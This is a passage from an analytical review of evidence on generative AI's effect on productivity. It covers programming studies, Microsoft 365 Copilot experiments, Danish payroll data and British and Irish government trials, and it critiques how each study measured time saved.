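*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programming published between 2022 and 2025. Nine of the studies measured time and the others mostly counted commits, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between the groups by the spread of results among individuals.

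The pooled effect was positive but moderate (g = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If productivity follows a bell curve, an effect of this size means that an average developer with AI would outperform about 63% of developers without it.

This average is of little use to a manager because the results vary so widely. The researchers estimate that 99% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. By a rough calculation from their figures, the effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.4, or from a serious slowdown to a very large gain.

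The setting explained about a third of the variation between studies. Laboratory trials found an effect of 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01. The last two did not differ significantly from zero, but only three studies took place in companies and four in open-source projects, so a sizeable gain is still possible in both. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and the rest 0.50, although this difference could be due to chance.

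Maier and colleagues found no sign that the gains had grown over time, and suggest that better models may not be driving them. This conclusion is weak because they added the studies one by one to a running average, which changes slowly even when new results are very different from old ones. The analysis also includes nothing from 2026, by which time agents were writing much of the code.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

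In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

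The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. However, developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some of the increase came in months when output rose among developers in general. To separate AI's effect from this general rise, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. If AI also caused the general rise, for example through shared tools, its full effect could be as high as a factor of 2.09.

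Even the estimate of 1.46 is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this difference may arise because productive people use AI more.

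Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI did little to help people working on large, mature projects.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't splitting work into smaller pieces, the most obvious way to game a public target. Features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming less likely, but longer pull requests don't prove that developers did more useful work, because AI tends to write wordy code.

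Neither the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose, so the extra code wasn't obviously breaking things. But people can only undo faults they notice, and they were reading less of the code. Reverts also don't capture code that works now but will be hard to change later.

### Where the work piled up

Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by reviewing less by hand. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging.

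The company's chosen measure showed none of this. It counted a pull request that a colleague had studied carefully the same as one approved without comment. Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Other data suggest the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the number of bugs rose by 9%. The figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and they don't show that AI caused the differences.

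*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents came into use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared after an adjustment for who had contributed the work, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

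### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task and submit a pull request. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately.

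The table shows the change in weekly output about five to seven months after adoption. The last column covers only what the autonomous agents produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
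| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The rows add up to the paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The commit and release figures aren't quite comparable, because the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. Without agents, commits still rise by 145%, far more than releases.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. It doesn't mean that nearly three times as much code was written overall. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. People may also adopt a tool just as they are getting busy. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting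 23% rise in commits. That could account for part of the AI effect, but not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Code is of little use until someone has organised, reviewed and tested it. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

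(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which the formula converts to 1.54 times as many files changed. Applying the formula again at each of the four remaining stages gives about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even if A is infinite, meaning that code is unlimited, the formula gives only about 9% more releases, so in this model autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain in releases possible from writing code faster.

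The model is a simplification, and the paper doesn't claim that it identifies the true process. It holds human effort fixed at every later stage, whereas real developers can use the time they save on coding to review code. The model does explain why agents achieve more than autocomplete. Agents also help prepare commits and pull requests, and their measured effects at those stages are mostly larger than the model predicts from the extra code alone.

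Better models seem to have helped as well. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after the company released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no significant extra gain for AI users after the same release, but by then it had few non-users left for comparison.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the 2025 surge to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share that got fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may lack the time to find and try them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

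In an interview with MIT's business school, reported in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends that companies use smaller teams and move people and money to the end of the process, where developers merge, release and maintain software. If a team already has a queue of unreviewed work, buying a faster code generator will mostly lengthen it.

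## Office assistants in companies, and what happens to the time saved

Programming and customer support are built largely around one activity. Most office jobs mix email, meetings, documents and other tasks, so AI can speed up one part a lot but the whole job only a little. The best evidence on such jobs comes from an experiment that tracked workers through their office software and a Danish study that linked surveys to payroll records. In both, AI saved its users roughly one to two hours a week, but it is much harder to say what they did with that time.

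### A lottery for Copilot licences

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is separate from the programming tool GitHub Copilot, is an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. It can summarise email chains, draft replies and answer questions about a meeting from the transcript. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested it in a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large companies, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies.

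The experiment ran from September 2023 to October 2024, when each company could buy at most 300 licences. Each agreed to assign at least 50 licences by lottery among at least twice as many workers. The companies chose who entered the lottery, and most entrants were early- or mid-career analysts, project managers and similar staff. As in Bono and Xu's trial, workers without the product could still use other AI tools.

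For up to 24 weeks after the lottery, Microsoft's software logs recorded when each worker opened an email, joined a video meeting or edited a document, but not what anyone wrote or said. The researchers could therefore measure time and count documents, but they couldn't judge the quality of the work.

More than 90% of the winners tried Copilot at least once, but the average winner used it in only 41% of weeks. The share of winners using it each week peaked at 55% at the start and settled at around 37%. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. The company someone worked for predicted their use better than how much email, meeting and document work they had done before.

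The table shows estimates from the May 2025 version of the paper. "Regular users" are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Per week | Before | Change, all lottery winners | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside the working day | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
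| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Email threads replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | 0.0 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

The figures for regular users are less reliable than those for all winners. Like Cui and colleagues, the researchers scaled up the difference between winners and losers. In this case, they assumed that regular users accounted for all of that difference. If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

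Dillon and colleagues first reported that users saved 3 hours of email a week, then 3.6. The latest version, from November 2025, gives 2 hours for the 80% of winners it counts as users. This is the best figure to quote for a typical user, because the calculation doesn't attribute everyone's savings to a minority. For a company buying licences for a whole department, the relevant figure is the average for all winners, which was 1.3 hours in the May version, or about 3% of a 40-hour week.

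The researchers' measure of email time may also exaggerate the saving. The clock starts when a worker opens an email and keeps running as long as she opens another within 15 minutes. Someone who glances at a new email every ten minutes all morning appears to spend the whole morning on email. If she reads the same emails in one batch, her measured time falls sharply, although she hasn't read any faster. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions, which is useful because it means fewer interruptions, but it isn't the same as saving hours. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a Microsoft report on an earlier sample from the same experiment, looked at the time spent reading emails and found savings of 7% for everyone with access and 18% for regular users, compared with 11% and 31% by the May version's measure.

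Regular Copilot users finished documents with several authors about three days sooner, a 25% saving on an average of 12 days, but they finished documents they wrote alone no faster. Neither result matches the 40% saving Noy and Zhang found on short writing tasks, but the measures are very different, because the Copilot experiment counts all the time from a document's first edit until 90% of the edits are done, including nights and weekends.

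Workers who were given Copilot used it most in meetings, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They attended about 0.2 more meetings a week, on top of an average of 10, and the share of meetings they joined late or left early rose by half a percentage point.

The latest version reports no detectable shift in the amount or mix of tasks that workers did. The finding is weaker than it sounds because the logs don't show content. An analyst who stopped formatting reports and started advising clients would look the same in the data if she still finished three documents a month.

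### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined whether AI use affects pay and hours. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful. Several are largely administrative, including office clerks, accountants, IT support specialists and human resources staff. The others include software developers, journalists and teachers.

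Two surveys each invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 answered each one. The survey in late 2023 asked about ChatGPT, and the one in late 2024 asked about all chatbots, including versions that employers had built or bought. Statistics Denmark could link the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The newest version of the paper, from March 2026, uses no later data, so it contains very little about agents.

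In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the original 2025 version of the paper, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a standard Danish week of 37 hours. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained people to use it, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Nearly 98% of users said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use did earn about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement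 earned 4% more. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they reflect selection into adoption.

The study didn't measure output, though people often cite this result as evidence that AI hasn't made workers more productive. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms that adopted chatbots produced more per worker. Recorded hours are a poor substitute, because a salaried clerk who finishes her email early usually gets paid for the same week. Pay is not much better, because employers may pass on only part of the gain. A 3% time saving allows about 3% more output, and the results rule out a pay rise that large. But if employers passed on only a third of the gain, pay would rise by 1%, which the study could easily miss.

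Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into clerical work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people into jobs they would otherwise lack the expertise for. That is possible, but newcomers may simply have more questions to ask a chatbot. The difference in earnings growth is weak evidence for either explanation, because people often change occupation for better pay and the comparison isn't with non-users who switched.

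### A small group reports most of the savings

A more recent American survey covers a much wider range of jobs. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that Northeastern University's AI & Society Survey collected from 20,275 workers between June and August 2026. Of these workers, 55% used AI for work less than once a month or not at all. A third used it at least once a month and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved.

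About 55% of workers use AI on the job, according to US Census Bureau data reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026). The Northeastern survey's total is the same if it includes the 10% of workers who had tried AI only once or twice. In the Census data, 27% named administrative tasks among their most frequent uses and 32% named writing, but researchers have run far more experiments on writing than on administrative tasks.

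If 9% of workers really save eight hours a week, their savings alone average 43 minutes a week across the whole workforce, or nearly 2% of a 40-hour week. But the total depends heavily on the people who report the biggest savings, and nobody checked their claims. The developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down. A few hundred respondents making the same mistake could account for a large part of the hours reported in this survey. The respondents also came from online panels, not a random sample of the population, and people who answer web surveys may be unusually comfortable with AI. Savings are probably very uneven, as the survey found, since use is uneven too, but the exact shares are less reliable.

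### Why large savings on tasks become small savings on jobs

Controlled experiments often find that AI cuts the time for a task by 20 to 50%. The savings across whole jobs are closer to 3%. These results are compatible, as a simple formula shows:

average saving = (share of workers who use AI) × (share of their time spent on tasks it helps with) × (time saved on those tasks) − (time spent on new work that AI creates)

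Suppose that 60% of workers use an assistant, and that it cuts the time they spend on tasks that fill 20% of their week by 40%. The average saving across all workers is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4.8% of working time. If checking AI output and other new work take up 1.8% of everyone's time, the net saving is 3%. These inputs are invented, and many other combinations would give the same result. Studies have measured some of them much better than others.

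The share of workers who use AI is the easiest factor to measure, and it clearly matters. In the latest version of the Copilot study, a saving of 2 hours per user comes to about 1.6 hours per licence, because a fifth of the workers who won a licence didn't count as users. In the American survey, 74% of workers with a graduate degree used AI regularly and 59% saved at least an hour a week, so about 80% of users saved that much. Among high school graduates, 30% used it regularly and 20% saved at least an hour, or about 67% of users. If high school graduates used AI at the same rate as workers with graduate degrees, and the new users were as likely to save that much time as the existing ones, 49% of high school graduates would save at least an hour a week. That would close about three quarters of the gap between the two groups.

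The new users probably wouldn't do as well, though. A warehouse worker may ignore chatbots because very little of his job involves text, so it is hard to separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of having suitable tasks. In the same survey, 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service. Either greater use or more suitable tasks could explain that gap. The Danish study doesn't separate these effects either, because the researchers deliberately chose occupations that suit chatbots. In the Copilot logs, email took up 11.7 hours a week, so even an assistant that eliminated it would save less than 30% of a 40-hour week.

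The time workers spend checking AI output is hard to measure. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites research in which workers who used AI put less of their effort into producing information and more into verifying and integrating it. Neither the Copilot experiment nor the Danish study measured the time spent checking. The Copilot logs may not even capture all of it, because they start timing email when a worker opens an incoming message, and she could spend a long time correcting a draft reply without opening another. Survey respondents who are asked for their net time saving have to remember how long they spent checking and subtract it.

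There is better evidence that AI creates new tasks. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. Around a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the new work fell on people who didn't use chatbots, such as teachers who now have to spot homework written by AI.

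New tasks don't necessarily use up all the time saved, and Danish workers mostly said they put it into existing work. About 85% of users spent it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer). This would explain why recorded hours didn't fall, and it suggests that employers benefited from the time saved. We can't tell how much, because an hour moved from email to a low-priority report counts the same as an hour moved to a client. Employers may also expect more work once AI is available. In the American survey, 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. But demanding employers may also be the ones who push AI hardest.

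### Has the organisation failed to adapt?

Many economists favour the explanation that companies haven't yet reorganised around AI. Dillon and colleagues lean towards it because workers with Copilot changed what they could change alone, such as how they handle their inbox, but not meetings, which need other people's agreement. They also consider whether Copilot makes meetings more useful, in which case people may hold more of them and cancel out any time saved. That should have changed the kinds of meetings people attend, but the researchers found little sign of this beyond a small rise in recurring meetings and a few more large meetings early on that were probably Copilot training.

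A further test by the researchers gives the reorganisation theory little support. If coordination were the obstacle, Copilot should have changed work more for people whose close colleagues also had it. They split the sample by how many close colleagues had a licence and found no statistically significant differences between the halves. Even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, which may be too few to change how a team works. A convincing test would randomly assign Copilot to whole teams or whole companies.

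Danish workers reported the most use and the largest benefits where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. But total hours, wage bills and the number of junior staff changed no differently at those workplaces than elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the early years of previous technologies, when companies spent heavily on training and reorganisation before any gain appeared in the statistics. The data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the gain is delayed or will stay small.

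Reorganisation also creates work, which may fall to people other than those who save time. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that a chatbot is simple to use because someone else deals with the complexity. Their example is a Morgan Stanley tool that writes up client meetings for the bank's financial advisers. The adviser gets a summary and a draft email within a minute, but the tool depends on data systems that must satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and specialists to oversee it all. The paper offers a theory and no new data, but the Danish answers fit it. The most common new task was fitting AI into the workplace, especially in IT support and software development, and some legal staff reported writing rules for its use. Much of this is administrative work, and neither the Copilot logs nor the Danish figure for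 time saved subtracts the hours it takes.

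## Government offices

Governments employ many people to process claims, apply rules and write to the public. Several have given AI assistants to thousands of their staff, in the largest trials of generative AI in administrative work. Most of these trials measured little besides staff's own estimates of the time they had saved.

### An experiment at Ireland's central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) is a small but stronger study, a randomized trial with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its staff. The tasks resembled the bank's work regulating financial companies. The researchers call it a field experiment, but the staff completed assigned tasks, so it was closer to a laboratory trial.

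Staff volunteered and chose between a task about documents and a task about data. Everyone first took a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them an application that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the rest worked without AI.

In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances, management and risks. The report in the first test was about 100 pages long. Two graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing who had used AI. In the data task, staff answered questions about a large insurance dataset, and the researchers knew the right answers. Staff without AI got the data in an Excel file with pivot tables, which summarise a spreadsheet by category.

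| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality, 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Documents: minutes | 50 | 33 | −34% |
| Data: score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |
| Data: minutes | 32.5 | 33.5 | +3% (not significant) |

The 17% gain in quality partly reflects how the researchers worded the questions. One asked whether the firm had clearly documented its organisational structure, and 35% of the staff without AI answered with little more than "yes" or "no". Another question had the same problem. Such answers earned 0 or 1 out of 4, however accurate they were. Fewer than 5% of the AI group answered that way, because the application tended to write longer answers. The gain fell to about 12% when the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and first test scores, although two other statistical methods put it at 16 to 18%.

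The time saving seems more reliable because it is so large, but staff timed themselves and nobody enforced the 60-minute limit. AI helped most with questions whose answers were in a single part of the report. It did worse on questions that required gathering information from across the document, which is much of what a supervisor has to do when reading such a report.

The fall in accuracy on the data task is harder to generalise from. Because staff chose their own task, many of those who picked data were already good at it, and 49 of 67 got full marks on the first test. They worked without AI in a familiar tool that works well, but with AI they had to put their questions to an unfamiliar application. A chatbot might be more useful to people who have never made a pivot table, but they mostly chose the other task. About a quarter of participants also dropped out of each task, partly because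 the bank couldn't reward them for finishing.

Still, the two results fit Dell'Acqua and colleagues' finding that AI's benefit depends on the task. Asking the staff how much time AI saves them on average would not have shown this.

### Four British trials of one product

The British government has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot more than any other AI assistant. The four most important evaluations differ in who got the tool, who answered the questions and what the answers measured.

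The largest experiment covered 20,000 employees of 12 government organisations between October and December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) said the experiment had used "a robust methodology".

The trial had no comparison group. Near its end, a survey asked users to pick a range for their daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Only 7,115 people answered, or 36% of those with licences, and they seem to have been unusually keen users. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while in Microsoft's usage data, which covered 14,500 licence holders, about 20% had not used it in the previous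 30 days.

The average time saved across all 20,000 depends on how much the people who didn't answer saved. If they saved half as much as the respondents, the average falls from 26 minutes to about 18, and if they saved nothing, it falls to 9. Both figures rely on the respondents' own estimates being correct.

#### Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the same trial and did its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff, so that the users would better represent the department. The department did not set aside a random group without Copilot for comparison, so this was not a randomized trial.

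For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked users to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About 32% returned a diary. The department then corrected the time savings for unused output and extra tasks, which most surveys don't do. If an official thought a briefing would have taken 30 minutes without Copilot and it took her 12 minutes with it, the department counted a saving of 18 minutes. It counted the 12 minutes as a loss instead if she threw the draft away or only did the task because she had Copilot.

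This correction may penalize new tasks that were worth doing, but it is a sensible way to count work that the tool creates. Most uses still showed small time savings after the correction, with the largest for written work. Scheduling and image generation took longer with Copilot.

The diaries also make the figure of 26 minutes a day look high. They list 1,424 uses of Copilot, or about 4.5 per person for the week. To save 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes a week, each use would have to save about 29 minutes. People probably forgot to record some uses, and the diaries cover only one of the 12 departments, but it is still hard to see how a few small savings a week could add up to more than two hours.

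The evaluation became known for finding no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, which TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* and Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* both put in their headlines. However, the department relied on diaries, usage data, interviews and a few observed tasks, none of which measures how much work it got done. It did ask six colleagues without Copilot whether they had noticed any improvement. They hadn't, but so few people could easily have missed a real gain of a few per cent.

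In the observed tasks, six people had Copilot and five didn't. Computing reports that the Copilot users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better, though they saved very little time on the emails. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions, but watching staff do the same task with and without the tool is a better method than asking them about it. A trial this size could easily have repeated the exercise with a few hundred people.

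#### Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, gave Copilot to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served. Unlike the other evaluations, the department's also surveyed a large comparison group of staff without licences, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas. Response rates were 48% among users and 27% in the comparison group.

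*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day. The evaluation used a comparison group, which should make this figure more reliable than the 26-minute estimate, but two problems with the calculation make the figure hard to use.

The first is what the 19 minutes refers to. The department asked about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated a daily saving for each:

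| Task | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 26 |
| Writing an email | 25 |
| Summarising information | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes and average 19.4, so the headline figure appears to be the average saving per task, not the total for the day. If all eight were right, a user would save more than two and a half hours in a working day of about seven and a half hours. But when the department asked users, only 30% said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

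Some of the individual estimates are also hard to believe, such as a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, since few officials can spend much longer than that on it. The cross-government survey put the saving at 9 minutes, and the diaries at Business and Trade showed a loss, although from only 14 uses. More likely, the people who got Copilot had different jobs from those who didn't. Someone who arranges few meetings would seem to have saved time on them whether or not she used AI.

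The other problem is that the estimate depends on how the department adjusted for such differences. It was 10 minutes with no adjustment and stayed between 10 and 12 after adjustments for grade, gender, age, type of job and health. When the department also adjusted for interest in AI, it rose to 19. The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance by polishing their emails, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them.

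That could be true, but the department asked people about their earlier interest in Copilot after they had been using it for months, and it acknowledges that their experience may have influenced the answer. Someone who saved a lot of time may remember having been keen all along. Adjusting for an answer that Copilot use has changed can push the estimate in either direction. The two groups also differed more in their interest than in anything else the department measured, so there were relatively few enthusiasts without Copilot to compare with the users. The estimate is not firm, because adjusting for this one question nearly doubles it.

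#### The tax authority

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, seems to have dealt best with the bias that keen volunteers introduce. It reportedly allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random across the department's roles. According to a short second-hand summary, Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, users reported saving 2 to 3% of their working week, or about an hour for someone working full time. HMRC reportedly reached this figure after correcting for uneven use and for differences in who answers surveys.

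Random allocation kept enthusiasts from getting most of the licences, and it could also have provided a proper comparison group. But the 2 to 3% figure still comes from users' own estimates of the time they saved, so it has the same basic weakness as the other figures.

### The four results on one scale

A full-time week in the British civil service is about 37 hours, so a saving of 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes a week, is about 5.9% of working time.

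| Trial | Who got Copilot | Survey response | Time saved | Share of a 37-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | Varied by department | 36% | 26 minutes a day | 5.9% |
| Work and Pensions, all adjustments | Volunteers and nominees | 48% of users, 27% of others | 19 minutes a day | 4.3% |
| Work and Pensions, without adjusting for interest in AI | The same | The same | 10 to 12 minutes a day | 2.3 to 2.7% |
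| HMRC | Reportedly a random group | Estimate corrected for it | About an hour a week | 2 to 3% |
| Business and Trade | 70% volunteers, 30% random | 32% | Small savings on most tasks | No weekly total |

The estimate falls by half or more between the trial with the weakest method and the one with the strongest. We should expect this if enthusiasts are more likely both to get a licence and to answer a survey about it. But the fall is less consistent than it looks in the table, because the rows for Work and Pensions treat 19 minutes as a daily total, as the department does, and it probably isn't one. Applying the cross-government survey's calculation to the direct answers from the department's users gives about 37 minutes a day, or 8.3% of the week. So by the same measure, staff at Work and Pensions reported larger savings than civil servants in general.

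The trials also weren't independent, because the Department for Work and Pensions, the Department for Business and Trade, and HMRC all took part in the cross-government experiment. Some of the same people may therefore appear in two rows. HMRC's staff also do different work from staff at a policy ministry, which could explain part of the gap.

The best guess from these studies is that each licence saves 2 to 3% of working time, or roughly an hour a week. HMRC's figure supports this estimate, and the cross-government result falls to 2.1% on the pessimistic assumption that people who didn't answer saved nothing. The estimate is also close to the saving shown in email records when private companies assigned Copilot licences by lottery. This agreement is reassuring because that experiment didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool, but it measured only time spent on email and may have overstated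 even that saving.

Other trials also make large claims from weak measurement. In June 2026, England's health service began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). That would be nearly 10% of a 37-hour week, more than three times HMRC's figure. UK Export Finance's *How can GenerativeAI help UKEF staff work more efficiently day-to-day?* (2025) describes a much smaller trial, with 30 licences. A trial that small can show what people like and dislike about a tool but not how much time it saves.

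The Australian government tried Copilot with about 5,765 licences across 56 agencies, and also relied on participants' own estimates of the benefits. The Australian Treasury (2025) reports that its staff used the tool less than expected, with most participants using it two or three times a week or less. It suggests that unrealistically high expectations at the start put some of them off. In the British cross-government survey, 82% of respondents used Copilot at least several times a week. Someone who uses it three times a week would have to save 20 minutes each time to save an hour a week.

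### What an hour a week is worth

HMRC rolled out Copilot on the basis of modest projected savings. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reports that it started with 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot projected that staff would save two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each per year, or a little under an hour per working week. Staff must also take a 90-minute course before they can use their licence, which takes as long as the time they are projected to save in the first week and a half.

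Whether the public benefits from that hour depends on what staff do with it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said they put it into other work, and about 60% said they used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. In interviews, staff mentioned projects they would not otherwise have got to. Nobody checked whether those projects were finished sooner or whether they mattered.

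Government staff also answer survey questions about quality very favourably. Among Copilot users at Work and Pensions, 73% agreed that it had improved their work. No independent grader assessed that work, unlike in Ireland. Staff at Business and Trade noticed that Copilot sometimes made things up, and the department found that they checked its output with varying care. One user at Work and Pensions had to check whether the results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start.

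Users also had a reason to overstate the time they saved, because the surveys took place while they were hoping to keep their licences. At Work and Pensions, 77% were "extremely interested" in an extension, and the department warns that this may have influenced their answers about time.

A March 2025 survey by the Alan Turing Institute has the same limits. Of the users surveyed, 79% reported higher productivity and 29% said more was expected of them. The productivity figure is as hard to interpret as any other self-reported gain. The figure on expectations is more interesting, because people have less reason to overstate a tool's benefits when they describe what their employer now wants from them. If the extra work expected takes longer than the time saved, an assistant can leave staff busier than before.

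### The missing caseworkers

Most of these trials tested Copilot on head office staff. The trial at the Department for Work and Pensions covered only central staff, in areas such as policy, finance and digital services. Jobcentre and other frontline staff, who do the department's main work of dealing with people who claim benefits, got no licences.

The cross-government trial included some frontline staff and caseworkers. They were among the most satisfied users, and around 75% agreed that Copilot improved their productivity. But very few junior staff answered the survey. Administrative assistants, the lowest grade, gave 14 of the 7,115 responses, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the staff whose job title best describes administrative work.

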